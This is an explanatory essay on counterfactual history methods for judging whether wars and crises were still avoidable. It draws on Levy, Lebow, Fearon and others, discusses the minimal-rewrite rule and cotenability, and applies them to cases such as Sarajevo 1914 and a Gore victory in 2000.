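# Counterfactual history methods for testing whether an outcome was still avoidable

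## What it means for an outcome to be avoidable

Counterfactual history is the study of what would have happened if some part of the past had gone differently. Historians and political scientists use it mostly to work out which causes mattered, and sometimes to decide whether a leader deserves blame. A narrower use is to judge whether a war, crisis or collapse was still avoidable at a given date. The analyst imagines a change to the historical record, argues about what would have followed, and checks the argument against theory and evidence.

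On the morning of 28 June 1914, a bomb in Sarajevo failed to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. He continued his visit, and Gavrilo Princip shot him. By early August most of the great powers were at war. Whether anyone could still have stopped the First World War on 28 June depends on three questions. The first is whether someone could have acted differently. This seems easy to answer, since the officials in charge could have ended the visit after the bomb. The second, which is harder, is whether ending the visit would have prevented the war. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow thinks that without the assassination the war would almost certainly not have come. The third is whether the peace would have lasted. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, doubts that it would have, because Russia was growing stronger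 and German leaders who saw this would have had more and more reason to fight soon.

In simple notation, the chance of lasting avoidance at date *t* is

A(t) = the highest value, over all actions *a*, of O(a) × P(a) × L(a)

Here O(a) is the chance that some actor could have taken action *a* at that date, P(a) is the chance that the action, once taken, prevents the outcome, and L(a) is the chance that nothing later causes the outcome anyway. Several measures taken together count as one action. In an invented example, O is 0.9 for ending the archduke's visit and P is 0.8. A reader who shares Levy's doubts might set L at 0.3, which gives a combined chance of about 0.22. A reader who expects the peace to hold might set L at 0.8, which gives about 0.58. These readers disagree only about the years after Sarajevo.

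In yes-or-no terms, an outcome was avoidable at a given date if some actor could still have taken a step that would probably have prevented it for good. This requires O(a) to be high enough for the step to count as a real option, and P(a) × L(a) to exceed one half. With the figures above, P(a) × L(a) is 0.24 for the doubter and 0.64 for the optimist.

The analyst must first define the outcome. Levy points out that "no war" in 1914 could mean no Austro-Serbian war or no world war, and could refer to that summer or to the next several years. L(a) tends to be lower for longer periods. The Spanish Armada of 1588 is an example of a change that might have succeeded and later been reversed. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, reports the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker's view that better weather or different decisions by commanders might have let Spain land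 an army, which would almost certainly have conquered England. But Philip II's successor was far less capable and would have inherited an overstretched empire, and Martin and Parker expect the English would soon have driven the Spanish out.

### Causes and counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Its usual form is "if C had been the case, E would have been the case". C, the antecedent, is what the analyst changes, and E, the consequent, is the result that supposedly follows. The link between them depends on connecting assumptions, which writers often leave out. "If I had struck that match, it would have lit" holds only because the match was dry, there was oxygen in the room, and sulphur and friction behave as they do. Fearon (1991) uses this example in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* to argue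 that a counterfactual is a shortened argument. In a historical case the missing premises are facts about the situation and generalisations about how people and states behave, and most of the disagreement is about them.

Anyone who says that one thing caused another in a single case is committed to a claim about what would have happened without the cause. Fearon explains why using degrees of freedom, which equal the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. A historian with one war and one suspected cause has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and with a negative number the evidence cannot support a causal claim. Fearon sees only two ways to get more cases. The historian can look for real ones that resemble the first but lack the suspected cause, or can imagine the same case without it.

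One of Fearon's examples is the "cult of the offensive", European leaders' belief before 1914 that striking first would bring an enormous advantage. To test whether it helped cause the war, a researcher could collect many international disputes, measure what the leaders in each believed about striking first, and see whether such beliefs were associated with escalation. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera instead imagined a 1914 in which leaders understood how strong the defence really was. He argued that they would have been slower to mobilise and that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Because Van Evera had spelled out this alternative, Scott Sagan could challenge it in detail. Sagan argued that armies built only for defence could not have made credible threats on behalf of allies, and that smaller wars might have become more likely.

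Researchers with large datasets still need counterfactuals. A researcher who treats a statistical association as a causal effect assumes that if the suspected cause had been different in those cases, the unmeasured causes would not have changed systematically with it. Fearon shows that this assumption is itself a counterfactual outside true experiments.

Removing *x* would have prevented an outcome, such as a war, only if *x* was necessary given everything else then in place. Showing that *x* contributed is not enough. Even if *x* was sufficient, the outcome might have happened without it because, as Levy notes, some other factor may have been sufficient too.

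Arguments about lucky or unlucky triggers most often go wrong here, by inferring that a large event was accidental because a small accident set it off. Levy warns against this inference and insists that the plausibility of the antecedent and the plausibility of the consequent, given the antecedent, are separate questions. A very small number of ballots in Florida decided the American presidential election of 2000, so a counterfactual in which Gore wins changes almost nothing before the election. Frank Harvey, in a book-length study that remains contested, concluded that a Gore administration would probably have invaded Iraq too, although many people assume it would not have. He based this on Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the pressure of public opinion. If Harvey is right, O was close to 1 on election day and P was low.

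Counterfactuals can also support the view that deep structural causes drove an outcome, by showing that a different leader would not have changed it. The historian Paul Schroeder asked what it would have taken to avoid war in 1914, and concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult.

### From Weber to lists of rules

Tetlock and Belkin remark in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996, reissued 2020) that historians have reasoned like this for at least two thousand years. Tacitus imagined that the general Germanicus would have outdone Alexander if he had been emperor. The modern method goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who wrote in 1905 that to find real causal connections "we construct unreal ones". Weber also wanted the analyst to change as little as possible, because people's behaviour becomes harder to predict the more one disturbs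 their aims and circumstances.

Many historians have rejected counterfactual reasoning, and *Virtual History* (Ferguson, 1997) collects their objections. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott discussed the idea that Christianity spread because St Paul escaped from Damascus. He argued that anyone who treats events this way has stopped doing history, which is concerned only with what the evidence obliges us to believe took place. Benedetto Croce's objection is more technical and holds up better. He observed that people who wonder how life would have gone had they never met a certain person imagine themselves unchanged, although meeting that person helped to make them who they are. Anyone who changes one thing in the past and keeps the rest fixed faces the same difficulty.

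The best-known critic of counterfactual history is the historian E. H. Carr. Levy sums up the charge as one of arbitrary, speculative and self-serving argument, in which the writer picks a turning point without good reason, invents what follows, and arranges both to suit a conclusion already held. Carr's own main complaint, in *What Is History?* (1961), was wishful thinking. He said that people who had suffered from the Bolshevik victory, or still feared its results, liked to dwell on the pleasanter things that might have happened instead, while nobody played this "parlour game" with the Norman Conquest.

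Yet Carr came closer to the method than his tone suggests. He wrote that historians often discuss the courses open to the actors before explaining why they took one of them. He also gave the example of an imaginary road accident in which Jones, who has drunk too much and is driving a car with bad brakes, kills Robinson at a blind corner while Robinson is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived had he not smoked, but a sensible inquiry would look into the drink, the brakes and the corner instead, because doing something about those might prevent other deaths. This is a good argument against arbitrary antecedents, but it is also counterfactual reasoning, since the brakes matter only if better ones would have made a difference. Lebow points out that Carr also reasons counterfactually in his history of the Soviet Union, where the claim that Stalin hijacked the revolution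 implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

The remaining criticism was that nobody had rules for telling a good counterfactual from a convenient one. Tetlock and Belkin proposed six rules, which Virmajoki (2020) discusses one by one in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. Lebow replaced the six with eight, and fifteen years later Levy drew up a different eight, though the lists overlap more than their lengths suggest.

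| Rule | Tetlock and Belkin | Lebow | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the antecedent, the consequent and the link clearly | yes | yes | yes |
| Keep the antecedent compatible with the connecting assumptions (cotenability) | yes | yes | yes |
| Alter as little of the real past as possible (minimal-rewrite rule) | yes | yes | yes |
| Use sound theory for the link | yes | yes, in a weaker form | yes |
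| Respect statistical regularities | yes | no | as part of theory |
| Find implications that can be tested elsewhere (projectability) | yes | no | as part of theory |
| Check the further changes that make the antecedent possible | no | yes | under cotenability |
| Allow for other things that change along with the antecedent | no | yes | under minimal rewrite and cotenability |
| Distrust long chains of steps | no | yes | yes |
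| Look for later developments that restore the original course | no | yes | yes |
| Get the starting conditions right for the whole path, not only the antecedent | no | no | yes |
| Compare the counterfactual with a rival one | no | no | yes |

Lebow and Levy disagree mainly about theory. Lebow dropped the statistical rule and the testing rule because the study of international relations has no generally accepted laws, and because supposed regularities about another country's motives have often been ideology. He asks only that writers name the theories and findings they rely on. Levy restored both rules as parts of the theoretical rule but loosened the statistical part, because he doubted that any statistics could settle whether Gore would have invaded Iraq. Documents and studies of a leader's beliefs may have to serve instead. Lebow also expects the rules to weed out poor counterfactuals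 but never to validate a good one, while Levy wants counterfactuals, combined with other methods, to help validate causal claims.

The 1996 list is incomplete as a test of avoidability. A counterfactual could pass all six tests and delay the war by only a year, because none of the six deals with L(a). The later lists fix this, but they do not fully answer Carr. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite set of supporting counterfactuals. Levy's last rule, to compare rival counterfactuals, makes such favouritism easier to see but does not show which school is right.

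Virmajoki objects that the rules are too strict, because if a change in X would have changed Y, then X helps to explain Y, however far-fetched the change. That seems correct for explanation, but a far-fetched change involves no action that people at the time could have taken, so it cannot show that the outcome was avoidable. Virmajoki grants that the minimal-rewrite rule is justified when the aim is to show that events could have gone another way.

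### Determinism

An older objection is that nothing was ever avoidable. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the state of the world on 27 June 1914 already fixed what happened on the 28th, and no official could have ended the visit. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work underlies the standard analysis of counterfactuals, took "if C, then E" to be true when, roughly, E holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which C holds. Under determinism, he allowed such a world to contain a "small miracle", a brief local breach of the laws that leaves the earlier past unchanged. (Political scientists use "miracle counterfactual" differently, for one whose antecedent could not realistically have come about but which helps them explore a theory.) In *Special-science counterfactuals*, List (2022) does without the miracle. Suppose that in one complete physical history state a1 can lead only to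 a2, and in another b1 can lead only to b2. A historian would describe both a1 and b1 as "Oswald at the window with a rifle", but a2 as "Oswald fires" and b2 as "Oswald does not fire". The historical situation therefore has two possible continuations, even though each physical state has only one.

Some scientists would reply that this openness only reflects ignorance of the physical detail. List answers that the best theories of human choice treat people's options as open, and that it would be unsystematic to accept indeterminism in physics and nowhere else. Historians probably don't need to settle the question, because determinism, if true, applies equally to every outcome and every date, so it cannot help them distinguish a war that was still avoidable in June from one that could no longer be stopped.

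### The order of work

An analyst who wants to make that distinction for a particular case proceeds roughly as follows.

1. State the outcome, the date, and how long the prevention would have to hold.
2. Choose the antecedent: a step that an identifiable actor could have taken, with as little change to the real past as possible.
3. Check that the altered history is consistent, then follow it forward to the outcome and past it, looking for anything that would bring the outcome back.
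4. Test against documents and other evidence whether the option was really open and whether each link would have held.
5. Repeat the exercise for later dates until no action leaves a good chance of lasting avoidance. The alternatives closed after the last date on which one still did. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as likelier than it looked beforehand, can push the analyst to put that date too early.

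## Choosing what to change

Suppose a historian wants to judge Ronald Reagan's part in ending the Cold War by imagining the late 1980s without him as president. Reagan could have lost the 1980 election, but he won it comfortably, so the historian would need a long story about a different campaign. Or the bullet that hit Reagan in March 1981 could have lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ. Lebow, who gives this example, finds the bullet more plausible. Changing the bullet's path also leaves almost everything before the shooting as it was.

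### The minimal-rewrite rule

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, changing the bullet is the better choice because it disturbs less of the real past. The rule limits only the antecedent (the change itself), so the consequent (what follows from the change) can be as large as the argument supports.

Max Weber justified the rule by arguing that people are easier to predict when less has changed around them, and his reasoning applies here too. If the bullet had killed Reagan, his vice-president would have faced the same Congress, voters and Soviet leaders, and historians know a good deal about all of them. They know much less about an America that had just re-elected Jimmy Carter. Levy compares the rule to experimental control, where two situations differ in only one respect, so that difference must explain any difference in the result. He accepts that no change to history ever alters only one thing.

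Levy adds as a corollary that a counterfactual is better the more likely its antecedent was beforehand and the less likely the actual event was. At the battle of Salamis in 480 BC, the Persians heavily outnumbered the Greeks and lost. A historian who imagines a Persian victory is replacing a surprising event with an expected one, which needs less explaining than the reverse. Levy says the same of a German victory on the Marne in September 1914.

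In philosophy, Fernandes (2024) similarly suggests, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, rewinding the universe to a time when the antecedent had a reasonable probability of coming about, then asking how probable the consequent was, given the antecedent. This suggests a rough way to measure the size of a rewrite by how far back one has to go before the change becomes a real possibility. For Reagan's death it is a few seconds, and for his defeat in 1980 it is probably months. The distance also matters for dating, because a step that had a fair chance only in 1980 cannot show that anything was still avoidable in 1981.

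Counterfactual histories often change a country's leader because a death or a close election can replace one person without altering the institutions or the balance of power. Some statistical evidence suggests that such replacements matter. Levy cites the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so the countries in the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Jones and Olken found that successful attempts, unlike failed ones, affected the likelihood of war and institutional change.

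Many of the neatest counterfactuals cannot show whether an outcome was avoidable, because they change something nobody controlled. A different wind in 1588 might have let the Spanish Armada succeed, which shows that the English victory was contingent, meaning that it depended on something that could easily have gone otherwise. To test whether the outcome was avoidable, a historian would need to change something like a Spanish commander's order.

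### Why small events come out ahead

Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, explain the rule using sets of possible worlds. A condition is necessary for an outcome if every world with the outcome also has the condition. Some necessary conditions are trivial. Oxygen is necessary for war, but it doesn't explain any war because it is also present in all the peaceful worlds. A necessary condition is more important the more closely the set of worlds with the condition matches the set with the outcome, because the condition is then closer to being sufficient as well.

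In an invented example, a crisis between two states could unfold in 1,000 ways, 100 of which end in war. The states are bitter rivals in 900 of the 1,000, and a particular border shooting happens in 125. All 100 wars involve both the rivalry and the shooting, so both are necessary for war.

| | Rivalry | Border shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with the condition | 900 | 125 |
| Chance of war, given the condition | 100/900, or 11% | 100/125, or 80% |
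| Worlds without the condition | 100 | 875 |

The shooting comes closer to being sufficient for war, and it is much easier to imagine not happening, since it is missing from most of the possible worlds. So, as Mahoney and Barrenechea conclude, comparing two necessary conditions tends to favour small events and contingent ones.

It is hard to establish that the small event was necessary. The more narrowly an analyst describes the shooting, the harder it is to believe that there would have been no war without it, because another shooting a month later might also have started one. "Some border incident" is more plausible as a necessary condition, but it is less important by the measure above and harder to remove. Mahoney and Barrenechea acknowledge this tradeoff between importance and plausibility.

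The preference for small events comes partly from the arithmetic of sets, and it does not prove that accidents govern history. The historian Francis Gavin fears that the counterfactual method could bias scholars towards accidents and individuals, which are easy to alter in a thought experiment, and away from complex or structural causes (summarised by Colin Elman in Elman, Ferguson and Mueller, 2017, *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"*). This bias does less harm in a study of avoidability, where the analyst is looking for something that a person could have changed, but it does harm if the analyst then calls that thing the main cause.

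Helen Zhao gives a different justification in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*. Sceptics such as the historian Robert Richards hold that events are so interconnected that changing one must unpredictably change many others. Zhao responds by describing a modular causal system, in which every cause has only one effect, although an effect may have several causes. In such a system, an investigator can vary one cause and observe its effect, knowing that nothing else has changed. Without modularity, a cause C might affect both D and E while D also affects E, and the investigator could not tell how much of the change in E came directly from C. Zhao thinks that modularity comes in degrees, and that historians who make only small rewrites will mostly be working on the more modular parts of the past.

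Zhao argues for this using the example of sauropod dinosaurs. Their enormous size came from a long series of developments, including a distinctive body shape, egg-laying habits and growing pressure from predators, each of which made great size more probable. Removing the size would require changing all of these. An outcome that needs a large rewrite therefore has many causal ties to its past, and historians who avoid large rewrites avoid the systems with the most such ties. Zhao offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case.

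The argument seems half right. It concerns an event's ties to what came before, but an analyst working out the consequences also needs the event to have few ties to what came after. A Gore victory in 2000 needs hardly any change to the past, yet Levy points out that it would have altered the president's advisers, the senior officials and relations with Congress all at once. Zhao's later article, *Counterfactual History* (2023), defends counterfactual history against the related worry that generalisations drawn from the actual past may give only weak support once somebody has rewritten an event. A small rewrite reduces that problem but does not remove it.

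### Tests of whether an option was open

If the antecedent is a decision, the analyst has to ask whether the person could really have made it. This is the O(a) in the formula for lasting avoidance, and scholars have proposed three main tests for it.

Niall Ferguson admits only alternatives that people at the time considered and recorded, on paper or in some other form that survives. Levy and Lebow both find this too strict. Records get lost, and people under repressive governments may be afraid to write down their thoughts. Lebow adds that the test excludes every change that comes from impulse, accident or oversight. In the forum by Elman and colleagues, Ferguson replies that historians have practically no other way of knowing what people contemplated. Elman suspects that the two sides are closer than they realise, since Levy mainly wants to admit interviews with witnesses and Ferguson already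 allows records other than paper.

Ferguson's practice suggests that the test is hard to follow. In *The Pity of War* he argued that Germany might have averted the First World War by being more militaristic, and relied on General Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the army. Lebow objects that the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and that Ferguson himself called larger military spending that year "politically impossible".

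The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen set a narrower test. They accept only policy options that were available, that the relevant actors considered, and that lost narrowly. Few people would deny that such an option was open. But the test can exclude other options that were also open, because a ruler who decides alone holds no vote that could be close, and a whole government can overlook an available option.

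Paul Schroeder's test is the widest. He wants historians to examine both the alternatives people saw and those they failed to see or take seriously, and to ask which other decisions they could have made "under the existing circumstances". Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Lebow answers that Europeans would first have had to realise that human action could affect the spread of disease, and their rulers would have needed the power to restrict travel and trade against the wishes of rich merchants. Large-scale quarantines against plague came only in the eighteenth century. The measures were an option people failed to see, but Schroeder's last condition rules them out because people could not have taken them at the time.

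Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, gives a reason to prefer the wider test. At the end of the nineteenth century, few people thought fundamental changes in physics were plausible, and then the changes came. The example shows that people at the time can be wrong about what is possible, although it concerns their expectations and gives little evidence about the choices open to them.

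Avoidability gives another reason to draw up the list with Schroeder's test and use the stricter tests to estimate O for each entry. A(t) is the highest value over all possible actions, so leaving a good option off the list can only make the outcome look less avoidable than it was. An option that lost by one vote should get a high O. One that somebody wrote down and dropped should usually get a lower O, and one that nobody noticed needs a specific argument that somebody could easily have noticed it.

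Levy says that an analyst who imagines leaders taking an option they neglected has to explain why they neglected it. If a message went astray in a system that normally worked well, or an erratic leader ignored the option for no clear reason, the counterfactual requires only a small change to history. The change is large if leaders passed the option over because they thought that the state lacked the resources, that the disadvantages outweighed the advantages, or that they would suffer for it politically at home. The analyst would then have to change the resources, the disadvantages or the politics as well.

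Levy draws a parallel with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A choice that the players would not make in the equilibrium is "off the equilibrium path", and Levy does not count it as a minimal rewrite. But many games have several equilibria, and he accepts a change from one to another. For example, if two states each want to mobilise only if the other does, both mobilising and both staying at home are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Levy accepts these changes on the grounds that they leave no actor worse off. That is not true of every game, since one side may do better in the equilibrium that really occurred. A safer reason is that no player has to act against its own interests given what the others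 are doing.

If analysts applied the rule about costs strictly, hardly any deliberate decision would count as avoidable, because leaders nearly always think the option they reject is worse. But Levy also holds that a rewrite gets smaller the closer leaders came to choosing differently. A cabinet that turns down a compromise by one vote has weighed the costs and almost accepted them. It is useful to ask how far the balance would have had to shift, though answering often takes research. Levy's example is whether the United States would have entered the First World War without German submarine warfare. Before treating its absence as a small change, a historian has to find out what German leaders wanted, how they saw the risks and what their domestic politics allowed. Levy counts this research as a benefit of the rule, since the historian learns something about the real case even if the change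 turns out to be too large.

### Objections to the rule

The political scientist Steven Weber thinks that requirements of this kind encourage lazy choices. Lebow quotes him against a stricter proposal by Fearon, that the antecedent should bring about the intended consequent and little else, but Weber's objections also apply to the minimal-rewrite rule. He argues that scholars will vary only familiar factors, whose effects they feel they already understand. He also argues that nobody can tell which change is "minimal" without a nearly complete understanding of the behaviour in question, and with that understanding "we would no longer need counterfactuals". Weber would rather use counterfactuals to change how people think than to provide evidence for an explanation.

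The point about understanding is weaker than it looks, because an analyst only has to see that one change is smaller than another, not find the smallest possible change. Nobody needs a full theory of American politics to make that comparison for the bullet and the 1980 election. Reliance on familiar factors is a more serious problem for judging avoidability. If every historian of a war varies the same three decisions and finds that no such change would have prevented it, the war will look unavoidable, even though changing a fourth decision might have prevented it.

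Schroeder objects that a major counterfactual changes too much to help explain what really happened, and a minor one changes too little. Levy replies that some small events have had very large consequences, and that a small change with no effect is also informative, because it suggests that the particular leader or choice did not matter much. Lebow's example of a small event with large consequences is the Duke of Alba's illness in 1572, while his army was putting down the Dutch revolt. His inexperienced son took over the siege of Haarlem and rejected the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the revolt. Philip II of Spain came to believe that the Dutch held out only because England supported them, and this led to the Armada. Each link in that story needs its own defence, but keeping the duke healthy is a tiny change that could plausibly have mattered.

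Schroeder is right about many other cases, however, and the method he used on 1914 avoids the dilemma. It starts with a different outcome and works back to the changes that outcome would have required. If one modest decision would have been enough, the real outcome was fragile, but if it would have taken a dozen difficult changes in several countries, testing small changes will show little except that they fail. Levy regards working backward as an equally valid form of counterfactual analysis. It is also a useful second search, because it can reveal combinations of measures that an analyst who varies one thing at a time would miss.

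Lebow accepts the rule but thinks the nature of the changes matters more than their number. Pascal's suggestion that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been ugly involves only one change, but there is no particular reason why her nose should have been different and no obvious way to bring it about. Several small, realistic changes may be more plausible, especially if they lead more directly to the consequent. For example, using invented figures, three independent steps with a chance of 0.8 each have a joint chance of about 0.51, which is far higher than that of a single step with a chance of 0.1. The advantage shrinks quickly as steps are added, since ten such steps have a joint chance of only about 0.11.

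Virmajoki goes further than Lebow and allows even far-fetched antecedents. He defends this with the philosopher James Woodward's idea of an intervention, which changes one thing and has no separate effect on the other relevant factors. If somebody pushes a barometer's needle down with a finger, no storm follows, which shows that the reading does not cause storms. This holds even in an abandoned house, where the weather is more likely than a finger to move the needle. In the same way, a historian who asks what would have followed from C can stipulate C. How C might really have come about is a different question, about some earlier event D.

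This is a good way to estimate P(a), but O(a) depends on the question about D that Virmajoki sets aside. The answer may also affect P. If only a convinced pacifist would have refused to mobilise, the analyst has to consider what else a pacifist in that office would have done.

### A Gore victory and the Iraq War

A Gore victory in 2000 is an excellent antecedent because the Florida count left it a real possibility until the end. It also breaks down into steps that people such as the officials who designed and counted the ballots could have taken.

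Frank Harvey finds more evidence for war under Gore than for peace, and concludes that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. He thinks people who argue that Gore would have kept the peace usually leave out a possibility. They compare the real history, in which Bush wins and war follows, with an imagined one in which Gore wins and peace follows, but they don't consider a third, in which Gore wins and war follows anyway. Harvey argues against what he calls "neoconism", the view that the neoconservatives around Bush caused the war. He names American dominance after the Cold War, intelligence failures and the effects of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the main causes. On his account, a series of individually rational policy choices then made each further step towards war harder to avoid. Ferguson praises him for using archival records to show that support for an attack went well beyond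 a neoconservative fringe.

Benjamin Mueller, the third contributor to the forum by Elman and colleagues, calls Harvey's method and evidence sound but his confidence excessive. He considers the conclusion that Gore would have done the same "thin, at best", because people can resist the pressures Harvey describes. His main evidence is Barack Obama's decision in August 2013 not to attack Syria. Obama later said that Washington's "playbook" tends to prescribe military responses and can lead presidents into bad decisions.

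The Syrian case proves that a president can refuse, but it is much weaker evidence about what Gore would have done in 2003. Obama was a different man facing a different country, and he could learn from ten years of experience in Iraq. Mueller's criticism also doesn't change the answer about avoidability. A Gore victory would count as a way of avoiding the war only if P were above one half. Even if Harvey was far too confident, and the true chance of peace under Gore was 0.4 instead of 0.1, the election would still fail the test. A critic would have to show that peace was more likely than war, and Obama's decision is not enough to establish that.

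Even if Harvey is right, the war may still have been avoidable, because he tested only one action, the election of a different president, and A(t) covers all actions. His own explanation suggests also testing better intelligence, which might have prevented the war under either president if faulty intelligence was a principal cause. Hillary Clinton, who voted as a senator to authorise the use of force, said four years later that she would not have done so "if we knew then what we know now". A politician's statement after a war has gone badly is poor evidence of what she would have done, but the idea deserves a test. Under Levy's rule for neglected options, that test should begin with why the intelligence failed. Correcting a few slips in agencies that normally worked well would be a small rewrite, but correcting long-standing habits that produced such errors would be a much larger one.

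### Miracle counterfactuals

Some people argue that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy in 1945. Levy objects that political systems usually develop slowly, and that whatever might have produced a Soviet democracy by then would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of the Cold War to democracy. Lebow makes a similar point about a democratic Russia after 1918, which would probably have needed a different economy, class structure and ideology, and perhaps different results in earlier wars. An analyst using Fernandes's method would have to go back decades to find a time when Soviet democracy had a reasonable chance, and at that point the Second World War would be in doubt as well. No actor in 1945 could have made the country democratic that year, so the example can't show whether the Cold War was still avoidable then.

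An implausible change can still help to test a theory. Levy allows a democratic Soviet Union as a miracle counterfactual for examining the claim that a bipolar system, one with two dominant powers, is inherently unstable. A theorist who holds that view should expect serious conflict even between two democratic superpowers. One who does not expect it must believe that the type of government also matters, and must revise the theory. Nobody needs to explain how the Soviet Union became democratic, because the exercise is about what the theory implies.

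Scholars have used a world without nuclear weapons in the same way. Fearon quotes Kenneth Waltz's remark that the United States and the Soviet Union would still have been far stronger than every other state if nobody had split the atom. Waltz meant that nuclear weapons did not cause bipolarity. John Mueller (not Benjamin Mueller, who made the argument about Gore) used a non-nuclear Cold War to dispute the claim that nuclear deterrence kept the peace. He argued that the superpowers would probably have avoided another large conventional war anyway, because they were broadly satisfied with what they had, remembered the Second World War and knew how destructive another such war would be.

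Lebow classes John Mueller's antecedent, a world without nuclear weapons, as a miracle because it means rewriting a century of science and politics. He still thinks it useful, and notes that researchers in other fields often work with unrealistic assumptions. Epidemiologists studying HIV, for example, may assume arbitrary levels of virulence or rates of infection to find out which combination of medical and social measures would best limit the virus's spread.

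Lebow notes that small changes to the past might have altered when states developed nuclear weapons but could not have prevented the weapons altogether. An analyst who asks whether the first bomb could have come two years later can look for a plausible antecedent, such as a decision about funding or staff that somebody nearly made differently.

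## Checking the altered history and following it forward

After choosing a suitable antecedent, the analyst has to work out what would have followed from it. Virmajoki thinks this is the more serious problem, and that philosophers have neglected it while arguing about which antecedents to allow. Because nobody can observe the results of something that never happened, every step after the antecedent depends on a generalisation about how people or institutions behave, and the analyst has to defend each generalisation.

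Some counterfactuals are easy to check. Tetlock and Belkin reject the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba in 1962 if the Soviet Union had not put missiles there, because American leaders had decided against an invasion, judging that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. This argument assumes only that leaders act consistently. It is harder to judge whether a younger scientific community would have accepted a new theory sooner. That requires evidence about ages and opinions in the field, and some confidence in the physicist Max Planck's principle that new ideas win because their opponents eventually die. Virmajoki's difficult case is how twentieth-century physics would have developed without Einstein's theory and Arthur Eddington's observation in 1919 that the sun's gravity bends starlight. The answer depends on what other physicists already believed, on how scientists in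 hostile countries dealt with each other around the First World War, and even on how much observations matter when scientists accept a theory.

Levy agrees that analysts must rely on theory more here than in ordinary history. He allows different theories for different steps, provided they are reasonably consistent with one another. His rules and Lebow's suggest four checks on the result: whether the assumptions fit together, what else the change would have altered, how many steps the argument needs, and whether something later would have undone the change.

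### Cotenability

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel modelled the nineteenth-century American economy without railways and concluded that it would have grown only slightly more slowly. He reasoned partly that Americans would have had a strong incentive to develop other transport, for example by building more canals and inventing the internal combustion engine earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to make cars would almost certainly have used it to make railways too.

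Elster objects that Fogel's argument fails the test of cotenability, which requires the antecedent to be compatible with the assumptions that link it to the consequent. For example, an analyst who imagines striking Fearon's match in a downpour can no longer assume that the match is dry. The conflict in Fogel's argument is less obvious because it depends on the state of engineering. Early cars would have needed advanced engineering, and it is hard to see why a country that had it would have lacked railways.

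Lebow quotes Elster's more general view that a theory must be weak enough to admit the antecedent and strong enough to give a clear conclusion, which leaves a narrow range of usable theories. Fogel, for example, imagines an America without railways that develops cars. A theory that people always invent the transport they need would explain the cars, but it would also rule out an America without railways.

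Levy mentions that laws, financial regulations or political pressure might have blocked railways without blocking cars. To rely on one of these, Fogel would have to add it to the antecedent and work out its other effects. His assumption that Americans would have dug more canals is much safer, since they were already digging them and needed no new technology to dig more.

Virmajoki defends Fogel on other grounds. An investigator who wants to know how much the railways contributed can stipulate that they were missing without explaining how that came about. This is reasonable, but it justifies only the removal of the railways. The claim that cars would have arrived early is about what would have followed, and it still has to be compatible with the antecedent. The quarrel was partly about particular applications, since *III. Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), a reply to Elster,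 found little disagreement in principle between Elster and many economic historians about how to use counterfactuals.

In political history, an analyst can easily break the rule by forgetting that other people would have reacted to the change. When John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons, he looked at the Cold War as it happened, including the Cuban missile crisis. Lebow replies that without nuclear weapons there would have been no missile crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to deter an American invasion of Cuba. Missiles with conventional warheads could not have done that, so he would have had no reason to send any.

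Ferguson's claim that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War has a similar gap. He gives Germany 300,000 more soldiers but leaves the French and Russian armies unchanged. Lebow points out that if France and Russia had each added half as many, the German generals would have been in the same position as before.

### Enabling changes

Lebow finds it reasonable to think that Richard Nixon would have bombed the missile sites if he had been president during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, and would not have had Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, arguing for restraint. An air strike might have led to an invasion of Cuba and then to nuclear war.

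But Nixon could have been president in 1962 only if he had won the 1960 election. His victory is an enabling counterfactual, a further change that makes the antecedent possible. It is a small change, since he lost very narrowly, but it would have put him in office by April 1961, when an American-backed invasion of Cuba was failing at the Bay of Pigs. If Nixon was hawkish enough to order the air strike, he could plausibly have sent American forces to rescue the invasion too. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

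An analyst who gives Nixon an even chance of removing Castro in 1961, which would have prevented the missile crisis, therefore cannot put the probability of a 1962 air strike above one half, however certain it seems that Nixon would have ordered one in a crisis. Stronger evidence that Nixon was hawkish makes an air strike more likely if the crisis happens, but it also makes the crisis less likely.

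The analyst has no easy way to make Nixon president after the Bay of Pigs. If Kennedy had died in the summer of 1962, Lyndon Johnson would have succeeded him. The analyst could follow Virmajoki and stipulate that Nixon replaces Kennedy in mid-October. That is a fair way to ask how much Kennedy's temperament mattered once the crisis had begun, but nobody at the time could have made the exchange, so it doesn't show which outcomes people could have brought about or avoided.

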